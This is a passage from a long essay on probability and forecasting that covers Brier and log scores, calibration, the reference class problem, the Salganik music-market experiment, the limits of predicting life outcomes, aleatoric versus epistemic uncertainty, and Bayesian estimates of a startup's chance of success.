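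Proper scores provide another argument for the sum rule. Suppose a forecaster gives Clinton 0.71 and Trump 0.39, which add up to 1.10. Taking 0.05 off each number lowers the total of the two Brier scores by 0.005 whoever wins. De Finetti proved that we can always change inconsistent forecasts to get a better score whatever happens, and that we can never do this with consistent ones. Unlike the Dutch book argument, this one doesn't assume an opponent who forces anyone to bet.

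The gap between the two sites' logarithmic scores, 4.61 − 1.25, is the logarithm of 28.6, the Bayes factor in favour of FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Princeton's. Someone who trusted the two models equally before the vote, and considered no others, should afterwards have been about 97 per cent sure of FiveThirtyEight's. Against Wang's 7 per cent the factor is only 4. Evidence builds up very slowly when forecasts are closer together. If candidates in Trump's position really won 29 per cent of the time, it would take about 130 elections, or more than 500 years, for the evidence to favour a forecast of 29 per cent over one of 20 per cent by 20 to 1.

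### Calibration

Forecasters who make many predictions can be judged by whether their probabilities match the observed frequencies. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she says 30 per cent. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) reports that experienced weather forecasters generally come close to this. The test doesn't assume that any given day has a "true" probability of rain, or that the days are alike in anything except the forecast.

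Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful, though. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated too. Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree about the same event. Imagine a very long record of elections in which the candidate behind in the polls sometimes wins, which we can call an upset. Paula looks only at whether the leader's margin is narrow or wide, while Eric looks only at whether the economy is weak or strong. Out of every 100 elections:

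| Lead and economy | Elections | Upsets | Paula says | Eric says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, weak | 20 | 10 | 35% | 30% |
| Narrow, strong | 20 | 4 | 35% | 10% |
| Wide, weak | 30 | 5 | 10% | 30% |
| Wide, strong | 30 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Paula gives a 35 per cent chance of an upset in 40 elections, and 14 of them end in upsets. She gives 10 per cent in the other 60, and six do. Eric's forecasts also match the results, with 15 upsets in the 50 elections where he says 30 per cent and five in the 50 where he says 10. Yet when the lead is narrow and the economy is strong, Paula says 35 per cent and Eric says 10. Their average Brier scores are almost the same, 0.145 and 0.150. A forecaster who used both the lead and the economy would score 0.133.

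Dawid also proved that a consistent Bayesian who gives a probability of rain each day, and learns the result before making the next forecast, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. This holds for all days together and for any selection of days, as long as she selects each day before knowing whether it rains. Each forecast already takes account of everything she has seen, so by her own probabilities the errors must average out.

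This is awkward, because real forecasters do turn out to be badly calibrated. If it rains on only 20 per cent of the days when a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, her listeners can reasonably treat her "30" as 20. She can't do so herself without giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid thought that this had "destructive implications" for the theory that rationality is consistency. A better response is to do what Jaynes did when his model fitted the data from Wolf's dice badly, which was to conclude that he had left something out. The forecaster should admit that her original list of hypotheses was too short and add to it, though she can't work out from the rules of probability when to do this or what to add.

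Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who doesn't learn the results as she goes along expects to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. Election forecasters usually have to forecast all 50 states before any of them reports a result, and a polling error in one state tends to appear in others. Wrong forecasts in many states in the same election are therefore closer to a single failure than to dozens of separate ones.

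### Which elections are like this one?

Paula and Eric disagree because of the reference class problem that came up with the face-down card. An election belongs to more than one class, and the frequency of upsets differs between them. Between the Second World War and the 2016 election, parties that had held the White House for exactly two terms tried for a third six times and lost five times. On that basis, Trump's chance was 83 per cent. But nobody had ever won the presidency without first holding public office or a senior military post, which would make his chance zero. Wang's low estimate of polling error came largely from the last six presidential elections, in which the final polls had missed by an average of 0.6 points on his measure. Somebody who included older elections with larger errors would have trusted the polls less.

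Frequentists have the most trouble choosing a reference class, because they have only frequencies to go on, and these don't show which class to use. Using every known fact doesn't help, since the class of elections exactly like 2016 has only one member. Dawid concludes that no entirely satisfactory method leads from group frequencies to an individual's risk. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) finds the same gap in debates about computer-generated risk scores. People often assume that if a score of 0.3 is calibrated within a group, it gives the probability for each member. Without further argument, that assumption treats a fact about the group as relevant to a person merely because she belongs to it.

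In principle, Jaynes's robot doesn't have to choose a class, because it must use everything it knows. If Paula and Eric gave it the full table, it would assign a probability of 20 per cent to an upset when the lead is narrow and the economy is strong. But suppose it knew only how often each combination of lead and economy occurs, and that Paula's and Eric's forecasts are calibrated. The share of upsets in such races could then be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent, which rules out Paula's 35. Maximum entropy gives about 19 per cent. This is close to the true share because, in this record, a narrow lead multiplies the odds of an upset by similar amounts whether the economy is weak or strong. If a strong economy gave leaders extra protection in close races, the estimate could be badly wrong. So the Bayesian also has to decide which facts matter and how they combine when choosing a prior. The advantage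 is that other people can see these assumptions and argue about them.

### Two ways to agree

Forecasters who disagree can sometimes reach agreement just by telling each other their probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

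Suppose Paula and Eric both know the whole table, but before one election she has seen only the polls and he only the economic figures. She announces 35 per cent and he announces 10. He can tell from her number that the lead is narrow, and she can tell from his that the economy is strong. Both now say 20 per cent, without having shown each other any data. Later work extended the theorem by showing that people can reach agreement after a limited number of such exchanges.

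Silver and Wang had the same polls and could read each other's forecasts, but they still disagreed. If both were consistent Bayesians and each knew the other was, they must have had different priors about polling errors. Jaynes would have faulted at least one of them and de Finetti would have faulted neither, as with the two doctors and the fever.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how people can reach agreement without a shared prior if they accept the same data. The method looks for cases where two forecasters differ by more than some tolerance. Suppose they differ by more than 20 points in a tenth of all cases. In at least half of those cases, the same forecaster gives the higher number. The two forecasters' averages for that group differ by more than 20 points, so at least one average is more than 10 points from the observed frequency.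 Shifting that forecaster's numbers to match the data lowers her Brier score by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. Brier scores can't go below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the two forecasters agree within the tolerance in almost all cases.

Paula and Eric therefore both say 20 per cent when the lead is narrow and the economy strong, and 17 per cent when the lead is wide and the economy weak. But they may still be wrong when they agree. When the lead is narrow and the economy weak, Paula says 35 per cent and Eric says 30, a difference within the tolerance, although half of these elections end in upsets. Checking Paula's calibration again would reveal the error, because her 35 per cent forecasts now cover only these elections. Roth and colleagues say that their method guarantees agreement, not truth. They also discuss Kasey, an imaginary man who is one of the few people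 about whom two models still disagree. They can't say what his true probability is, but they suggest that because such cases are rare, we can refer these people to experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

The method requires many cases, so it suits insurance and medicine much better than presidential elections. Silver and Wang could have used it on their state and Senate forecasts, but not on their forecasts for the presidency alone.

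### Is calibration evidence of physical chance?

Paula and Eric are both calibrated, but an election can't have a physical chance of both 35 and 10 per cent. So forecasters can be calibrated year after year without finding real chances, though a believer in physical chance might say they couldn't.

Roth and colleagues describe two worlds that nobody could distinguish by their rain records alone. In one, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated in both, although in the second world God had already settled which days would be rainy.

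A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Oakes (1985) showed that no prior guarantees calibration whatever happens, because an adversary who knew the forecaster's method and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem by choosing some of the forecasts at random. Their procedure produces calibrated forecasts for any sequence of wet and dry days, without using any meteorology.

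Believers in chance still have a better argument. Tests that compare two forecasters can distinguish one who knows the chances from one who doesn't, even though no test of a single forecaster can. Dawid proved in 1985 that if two forecasters are calibrated on every selection of days that a computer program could make, their forecasts must become practically the same in the long run. So there seems to be something for them to converge on. Dawid's later survey describes these values as relative to a given body of information and usually impossible to compute. That fits Jaynes's view better than Popper's, because someone with more information can be calibrated with different numbers, as a forecaster who used both Paula's and Eric's facts would be.

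Frequentists can use calibration to give 28.6 per cent a meaning for a single election. In Spiegelhalter's favourite definition, which he adapts from Alan Turing and Scientific American reprints, the figure means that the predicted event should happen on 28.6 per cent of all the occasions when the forecaster makes the same judgement. Calibration is a good way to check a forecaster. But *The calibration question* (1984) objects that such frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. The objection seems right, because however good Paula's record was, we could improve her forecast for one election by telling her about the economy.

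How often it rains, or underdogs win, after a given kind of evidence is a fact about the world. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, compares probabilities to straight lines, which belong to mathematical models but which we can still check against reality. A surveyor's triangle can be very accurate even though no line on the ground is perfectly straight.

### "A fair chance"

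In 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a CIA-sponsored plan to invade Cuba. According to Spiegelhalter, they put the chance of success at 30 per cent, which became "a fair chance" in the report to Kennedy. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, was a disaster.

One failure doesn't show that 30 per cent was the right number, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had seen it. But he could have weighed a 70 per cent chance of failure against what he hoped to gain. "A fair chance" could mean almost anything, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Some organisations now define such words. British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean 55 to 75 per cent, while the UN's climate panel uses it to mean at least 66 per cent.

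People misread numbers too. Silver told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that an event with a 30 per cent chance is "a pretty likely occurrence", and that people shouldn't have been so surprised by Trump's victory. Wang decided to stop emphasising probabilities, partly because readers mistake a 70 per cent chance of winning for 70 per cent of the vote. He preferred to say that a candidate leads by two points, plus or minus two. That describes the polls more clearly, but readers need the probability to make a decision, and they have to work it out themselves.

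By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024.

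## A hit song in eight parallel markets

FiveThirtyEight could rerun the 2016 election only on a computer, but three researchers at Columbia University reran a small piece of social history with real people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew and download them for free. The researchers chose the bands by taking a random sample from a music site and dropping any that had toured widely or attracted many visitors to their page.

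The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for teenagers. Anyone who played a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it. A fifth of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

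The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top, so visitors could easily see what others had chosen.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Quality here means how much visitors like these wanted the song when nobody influenced them. To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the difference in a song's market share between every pair of worlds. For example, a song with market shares of 2, 3 and 7 per cent in three worlds would score (1 + 4 + 5)/3, or about 3.3 percentage points.

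This score would be above zero even if nobody copied anybody, because the worlds contained different people. In the first run a world had about 830 downloads, so an average song got about 17, and chance differences in who took part could easily change that by four. The researchers therefore split the independent group at random into two halves, each about the size of a world, compared them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The eight worlds clearly differed from one another more than the halves did. All eight were also more unequal than the independent group, with bigger hits and bigger flops. Both effects were stronger in the second run.

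Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, Watts recalled a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

### What the eight worlds show

The experiment gives a frequentist a count of how often the same song succeeds when history starts again, which she never has for an election. But eight worlds is a small sample, and a song that came first in none of them might still come first in as many as three worlds in ten over a long run. The frequency also depends on more than the song. The way the page displayed the songs changed how widely their success varied, much as the frequency of heads for Jaynes's jar lid depended on how he threw it.

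Salganik and colleagues called the differences between worlds "inherent unpredictability", and they were right that no measure of a song's quality could remove them. They went further when they concluded that outcomes have limits on their predictability "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The eight groups were alike on average, but they consisted of different people who arrived in a different order. Someone who knew every visitor's tastes, arrival time and world might have predicted all eight charts, just as Dan predicted the coin from its launch. Nobody could have collected this information in practice, and studying the songs more closely wouldn't have helped, because the missing information was about the listeners and when they arrived.

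### How small differences grow

A simple model, named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how copying can produce such results. Suppose a market has two equally good songs, A and B, and each starts with one download. Every visitor downloads one song, with probabilities in proportion to the counts so far. If the first visitor takes A, the second takes A with probability 2/3. Once n visitors have chosen and a of them took A, the probability that the next one takes A is

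(a + 1)/(n + 2).

If visitors ignored the counts and were equally likely to choose either song, A's share after 1,000 downloads would almost certainly be between 45 and 55 per cent. With copying, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so half the time one of the two identical songs ends up with at least three quarters of the market.

The formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the next patient's probability of a cure in the medical trial. The doctor was learning about a cure rate that existed from the start, whereas here the copying creates A's long-run share. Yet any given sequence of outcomes is exactly as probable in one case as in the other. If 70 of the first 100 visitors take A, its long-run share will probably be between 60 and 78 per cent, the same range as for the drug's cure rate after 70 cures.

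A person who watches one market can't tell whether A was more appealing all along or only lucky early on. De Finetti's theorem lets her reason as if A had an unknown fixed chance, but it doesn't imply that this chance existed before the first download. If she could watch eight copies of the market, she could soon tell, because a song with a fixed appeal would get about the same share in all of them, whereas copying would give it a different share in each. Real visitors copied much less than this model assumes, but enough for the difference to show.

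### Three reasons why forecasts fail

A forecast of a hit can fail because nobody measured some relevant fact, because small early differences grew, or because the forecaster's model used the available facts badly.

| Why the forecast failed | Example from the music market | Could it be physical chance? | How Jaynes would describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured facts | Nobody asked visitors which bands they already liked | No, because the facts were already settled | Missing information that someone could get |
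| Growing differences | The first few visitors happened to like the same song | Only if chance decided who came first | Missing information that nobody could get in enough detail |
| A bad model | The forecaster ignored the download counts | No | A mistake in reasoning |

The growing differences between worlds are the part of the result most plausibly due to physical chance. But copying only magnifies whatever happened early on, so any physical chance must already have been in the arrivals, just as any in a coin toss must be in the launch. Quantum events might influence when people visit a website, and if they do, some of the variation between worlds is physical chance. The experiment can't show how much, because ordinary unrecorded causes would produce the same variation.

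### Posts on Twitter

Watts later worked with Martin, Hofman and others on a much larger test, reported in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They tried to predict how often people would share a link on Twitter, using only information available before it was posted. They had 852 million tweets from 51 million users. They fitted their models to three weeks of data and tested them on the following week.

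They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. A model that predicts the average every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Models using only facts about the content scored below 0.05, even when those facts included how well the same link had done before. The best model, which used the sender's past success, scored 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets with complete data. A model using only the sender's average number of past retweets did almost as well as one using all the facts.

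Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was intrinsic randomness, though they admitted that better data or models might still be found. The inference is weak, because the result shows only that the facts they had thought of added little. They also argued that an earlier model, which scored 0.34, must have been limited by real randomness because it was well calibrated. But Paula's and Eric's election forecasts were both calibrated, and someone who knew what both of them knew could do better than either.

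Their simulation is more informative. They built an artificial network of 7 million accounts, in which each account that received a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They ran 8 billion cascades and asked how well someone could predict a post's reach if she knew exactly who had sent it and how infectious it was. If all posts were equally infectious, her R² was about 0.93 at realistic settings. If infectiousness varied by 15 per cent between posts, it was only 0.60, probably because the more infectious posts had more variable results. Small increases in her error could also lower her R² considerably. In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when her error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

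The simulation is good evidence that nobody will predict viral posts accurately from the sender and the content. It isn't evidence of physical chance, because the programmers put the randomness in. "Perfect knowledge" here meant perfect knowledge of only two quantities. Simulations like this normally get their random numbers from a deterministic program, so anyone who also knew that program and its starting number could predict every cascade.

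The researchers left out forecasts made after a post has begun to spread, which they called "peeking". Such forecasts are much more accurate, but they don't show how to make a successful post. For Jaynes, peeking is just using more information.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik later led a test of how well children's lives can be predicted. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around the year 2000. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams used the records from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. They had 12,942 facts about each child, and the actual outcomes for 2,121 children to learn from.

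The best entry for school grades had an R² of 0.19, so its typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four variables picked by an expert.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They began by splitting the average squared error of a prediction in two:

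total error = spread of outcomes among people with identical records + squared error in estimating the average for those people.

Suppose children with one particular record have grades that average 3.0, with a variance of 0.36. If a model predicts 2.8 for them, its average squared error is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Lundberg and colleagues call the 0.36 *irreducible error* and the 0.04 *learning error*.

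The interviews revealed three causes of irreducible error. First, some events happened after the records ended. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and her grades fell. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but got 1.75 in a term when he took his online classes in the basement and played video games. Second, other facts existed by age nine but weren't in the records. Lola, who did much better than predicted, had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning. Third, some survey answers were too crude. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

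These stories show that such causes exist, but not how much each contributes. The researchers chose many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly, and a family can usually find some reason for an unexpected grade afterwards. As a precaution, the main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Learning error has a simpler cause. Even if all 12,942 facts were yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived, so a model can't learn the average for each record from similar children. Asking more questions reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error unless researchers find many more families.

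The word "irreducible" is misleading here. Lola's neighbour contributed to the irreducible error only because nobody had asked about her. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that statements about predictability are always conditional on a set of information, and that lives that are hard to predict today may be easy to predict later. Lundberg and colleagues could agree, since they defined irreducible error as fixed by the prediction task. Yan and Rahal still believe that some randomness would remain after all possible research, but they think nobody can tell how much. Jaynes would have agreed with all of this except that some randomness would remain.

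### Newer tests

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (autumn 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families instead of six, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For nearly a third of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a formula with a single variable was 0.01.

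The few successful predictions were mostly of things that change slowly or follow a regular course. The R² was 0.63 for whether a child's parents were married to each other and 0.62 for the child's height. A formula that used only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted height as well as the best model.

The Dutch study had far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models were trained on government records of about 4 million people, and others on a survey with known outcomes for only 987. The competition scored the models by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of people predicted to have a child who did with the share of people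 who had a child whom the model had identified.

| Prediction of a birth within three years | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model using government records | 0.59 |
| Survey, using only people's stated intentions | 0.64 |
| Best model using the whole survey | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling for the survey | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The scores for the two kinds of data aren't strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey. But when the researchers tested both of the best models on the same people, the one trained on 4 million government records still did slightly worse. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child, and the records contained no good substitute for the answer. This is unsurprising if probability is a state of knowledge, because the survey captured something relevant that people knew and the records left out.

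To estimate the ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose intentions were perfectly known and never changed. They left to chance how soon a couple conceives, whether a pregnancy ends in a birth, and whether contraception fails. They concede that some of this chance may be a lack of knowledge, since genes and the environment affect fertility. They still call much of the variation irreducible in practice, because predicting it would also require data on single cells and monthly cycles that researchers will probably never have. Jaynes could have accepted this careful wording.

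Other kinds of information may improve predictions more than extra rows of the usual data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* uses essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Language models' predictions from the essays were at least as accurate as predictions from genes and from experts.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers and machine-learning researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from randomness in the process itself, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, defines epistemic uncertainty as the part we can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as the part we can't. In its example, one weather forecaster is very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and another says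 20 per cent but has little data and could easily be wrong.

Jaynes would have called all uncertainty epistemic, but his theory can still express a useful difference between the forecasters, which is how much their probabilities would change if they learned more. Ana and the person who knew that the toss was symmetrical both gave heads a probability of one half, but a run of heads would change only Ana's probability for the next toss.

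Which uncertainty counts as irreducible, or aleatoric, depends on what we measure. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. To a forecaster who records only which side of a coin starts up, the remaining 49 per cent chance of error looks aleatoric, but filming the toss with a high-speed camera removes nearly all of it. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model.

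Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. We can picture the example in the proof as two machines. The left one tosses a fair coin. The right one always shows the same face, but nobody knows which, and heads and tails are equally probable. We want to predict the right machine's result, but all our data come from the left one.

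Our uncertainty is entirely a lack of knowledge, since anyone who knew the hidden face would have none. A million more tosses on the left wouldn't reduce it, but one try on the right would remove it. So we can't call uncertainty "reducible" without saying what kind of data we may collect. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: what would remain even if we knew the hidden facts, what more of the same data would remove, and what only a different kind of data would remove.

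Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They argue that researchers use the two words for several different quantities and confuse a model's predictions with the process that generates the data. Jaynes would have recognised the second mistake as the mind projection fallacy. They propose starting from a decision and its possible losses. A person's uncertainty is then the loss she expects, by her own probabilities, if she makes the best choice. The reducible part is how much she expects further data to lower that loss. If the loss is the logarithmic score, her uncertainty is the entropy of her forecast, as it was for the election forecasters.

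Their proposal seems better than the old division because it doesn't require anyone to decide what is truly random before choosing what to measure. But it doesn't rule out physical chance. If some events have physical chances, a forecaster's expected loss will stop falling at some point, whatever she measures. They claim only that she can't recognise that point by looking at her own model.

A record company faces a problem like the one with the two machines. It can measure a new song's quality as precisely as it likes by playing it to thousands of isolated listeners, and this will help it avoid the worst songs. But it can't learn from these tests who will hear the song first or whom they will influence. It would learn more about that from the first hundred downloads in the real market than from another ten thousand isolated listeners.

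## A founder's chance of success

Salganik and his colleagues could release the same 48 songs in eight separate worlds, but nobody can do this with a company. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, made this point to a Stanford University class in 2012. According to a student's notes, *Peter Thiel's CS183*, he called statistical tools "meaningless if you have a sample size of one". To find out whether Facebook owed its success to luck or skill, we would have to start it 1,000 times under identical conditions. We would credit skill if it succeeded every time and luck if it succeeded only once.

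Even this impossible experiment wouldn't answer the question. If the conditions were identical, all 1,000 Facebooks would probably end the same way, just as Diaconis's machine always gets the same result from the same launch. A winning lottery ticket would also win all 1,000 times if the balls always started in the same positions, so winning every time wouldn't show skill. The reruns would have to differ in something, and the share of successes would depend on what we chose to vary. Facebook might nearly always succeed if we changed only which Harvard students signed up first, but much less often if we also changed which rivals it faced.

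For Jaynes, a company's 10 per cent chance of success, like Trump's chance of winning in 2016, describes what somebody knows and doesn't depend on repeating the event. We can apply Bayes's theorem to one company, as a doctor does to one patient, even though we can't estimate a frequency from a sample of one.

Thiel relied on statistics himself when he argued that skill matters more than people think. He observed that Steve Jobs, Jack Dorsey and Elon Musk had each built more than one company worth over a billion dollars. This count of repeated successes is good evidence against pure luck. Thiel acknowledged the objection that a founder's first success may lead to later ones by bringing money and contacts.

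### How many businesses survive

An outsider who knows only that a company is new can start from a base rate. About half of new American businesses are still open after five years. Of the business establishments born in 2013, 34.7 percent were still operating ten years later, with rates ranging from 24.5 to 50.5 percent across industries (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). Sherwood News (2025) reports that roughly one in five businesses reaches year 20.

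WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) gives newer figures for one state. Of the 75,380 places of business that opened there in the year to March 2021, 34,036 were still operating in March 2026. The last column of the table comes from a simple model, explained below.

| Years after opening | Still open | Closed that year, of those left | Still open in the model |
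|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.6% | 23.4% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 14.4% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 13.1% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 11.4% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 10.3% | 45.0% |

A place that has already lasted two years therefore has a 69 per cent chance of reaching five, for someone who knows nothing else about it. The model produces nearly the same figures even though no business in it grows safer with age. In the model, 76 per cent of new places are sturdy and lose a tenth of their number every year, while the other 24 per cent are fragile and lose two thirds. After a year, 90 per cent of the survivors are sturdy. The outsider's probability rises because a business that survives is more likely to be a sturdy one. Real businesses no doubt improve too, but nobody can tell how much from the survival figures alone.

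The base rate also depends on what counts as a business and as success. The federal figures count each location separately, so a chain's fortieth shop is a new business. They also leave out anything that closes before its first March, as the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025) explains, so they would miss a café that opened in April and closed the following February. Britain's Office for National Statistics' *Five-year business survival rate* (2025) counts a business as surviving if it was active at any point in the fifth calendar year after the year it was born. A business that opened in December 2019 and closed in January 2024 would therefore count as surviving after just over four years.

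None of these figures measures success as most founders would understand it. An owner may close a profitable shop to retire, or keep one open for years while earning less than in her old job. If success means sales of $10 million or a large profit for investors, the base rate is far below a half.

### Three people and one start-up

Suppose Lena has started a company whose software fills dentists' cancelled appointments. Success means reaching $1 million in annual sales within five years, which one in ten companies of this kind does.

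Tess, a retired teacher whom Lena has asked for money, knows only this base rate, so her probability that the company will succeed is 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. To update these odds by Bayes's theorem, we multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the company will succeed divided by its probability if the company will fail.

Hugo, a professional investor, knows that Lena managed dental clinics for eight years. He thinks such experience is twice as common among founders who succeed as among those who fail, so he puts the odds of her success at 2 to 9, a probability of 18 per cent. Lena also knows that a prototype worked well in her old clinic. She thinks this result is twice as probable if the company will succeed as if it will fail, so she puts the odds at 4 to 9, or 31 per cent.

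Then a chain of clinics pays for a three-month pilot. Tess thinks 60 per cent of companies that eventually succeed have found such a customer by this stage, compared with 20 per cent of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds become 3 to 9 and her probability rises to 25 per cent. Hugo uses the same ratio and reaches 40 per cent. But Lena knows that the chain's manager is an old friend who would probably have agreed anyway. She puts the probability of the pilot at 90 per cent if the company is going to succeed and 75 per cent if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.2.

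| Person | What the person knows | Before the pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess | The base rate | 10% | 25% |
| Hugo | Also Lena's experience | 18% | 40% |
| Lena | Also the prototype and the friendship | 31% | 35% |

Hugo is now more confident than the founder. If Lena told him about her friend, he would return to 21 per cent. All three have reasoned correctly from what they know, as the four observers of the coin did. But Hugo should have asked how the pilot came about, for the same reason we had to ask how the card player came to name the ace of spades.

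Before the pilot, Tess could also work out that a refusal would halve her odds and leave her at 5.3 per cent. She gave the pilot a probability of 24 per cent, so the weighted average of the two possible results was 0.24 × 25 + 0.76 × 5.3, or about 10 per cent. Consistency requires this average to equal her starting point. If a founder expects a test to make her more confident on average, she either has a reason to be more confident already or is planning to explain away bad results.

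The weak point is the likelihood ratio of 3. Nobody has counted pilots among successful and unsuccessful dental software companies, and if the right ratio were 2, Tess's estimate would be 18 per cent. Choosing which companies to count would also bring back the reference class problem. The calculation does show that Tess and Hugo should argue about how often companies that later fail win paid pilots.

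### What founders believe

In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Eighty-one per cent rated their chances of success at 7 out of 10 or better, but only 39 per cent rated other businesses like theirs that highly. Thirty-three per cent rated their own chances at 10 out of 10, according to *Entrepreneurs* (Åstebro, Fossen and Gutierrez, 2024).

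Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested a possible explanation in a 1999 experiment. In each round, participants simultaneously decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant beyond the market's capacity lost $10, so the entrants as a group earned nothing if five too many entered. The ranking was random in some rounds and based on performance on puzzles or trivia questions in others.

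More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The effect was strongest among participants who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called *reference group neglect*. The experiment shows that people can make this mistake with money at stake, but the players were students answering quizzes for small sums, so it can't show how often real founders make it.

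Later evidence is mixed. Åstebro and colleagues cite Scott Shane's finding that American entrepreneurs put their odds of reaching $10 million in sales about five times too high. David de Meza and colleagues found in 2019 that optimism lowered entrepreneurs' earnings because it led people to start businesses when they would have done better not to. But in 2013 Håkan Holm and colleagues found that Chinese entrepreneurs were more eager than other people to compete on their own skill. These entrepreneurs did not consistently misjudge how well they would do, so some founders may simply like competing.

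Founders also get results from the market, which might correct their beliefs. *Verdicts, Not Evidence* (2026), which lists Anthropic's AI model Claude 5 Fable as its author, analysed the business researcher Ethan Mollick's survey of 9,322 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Kickstarter creators choose a funding goal and get the money only if pledges reach it. Among projects that raised similar amounts, creators who beat their goal by more were more confident about running another campaign. Their confidence jumped at the goal and stopped rising once pledges were about 25 per cent above it. Decisions to go full-time, found a firm or hire people followed the amount raised instead.

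According to Claude 5 Fable, founders look at whether they passed the test and ignore most of what it showed about demand. This is less certain because the survey asked creators whether they would succeed in raising funds in another campaign "of similar size". Such a campaign has to beat its goal, so it was reasonable for them to judge by how far they had exceeded their last goal. A better sign that founders ignore information is that creators who had launched partly to see whether there was demand responded to the result no more than the others did.

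### Error, private information or selection

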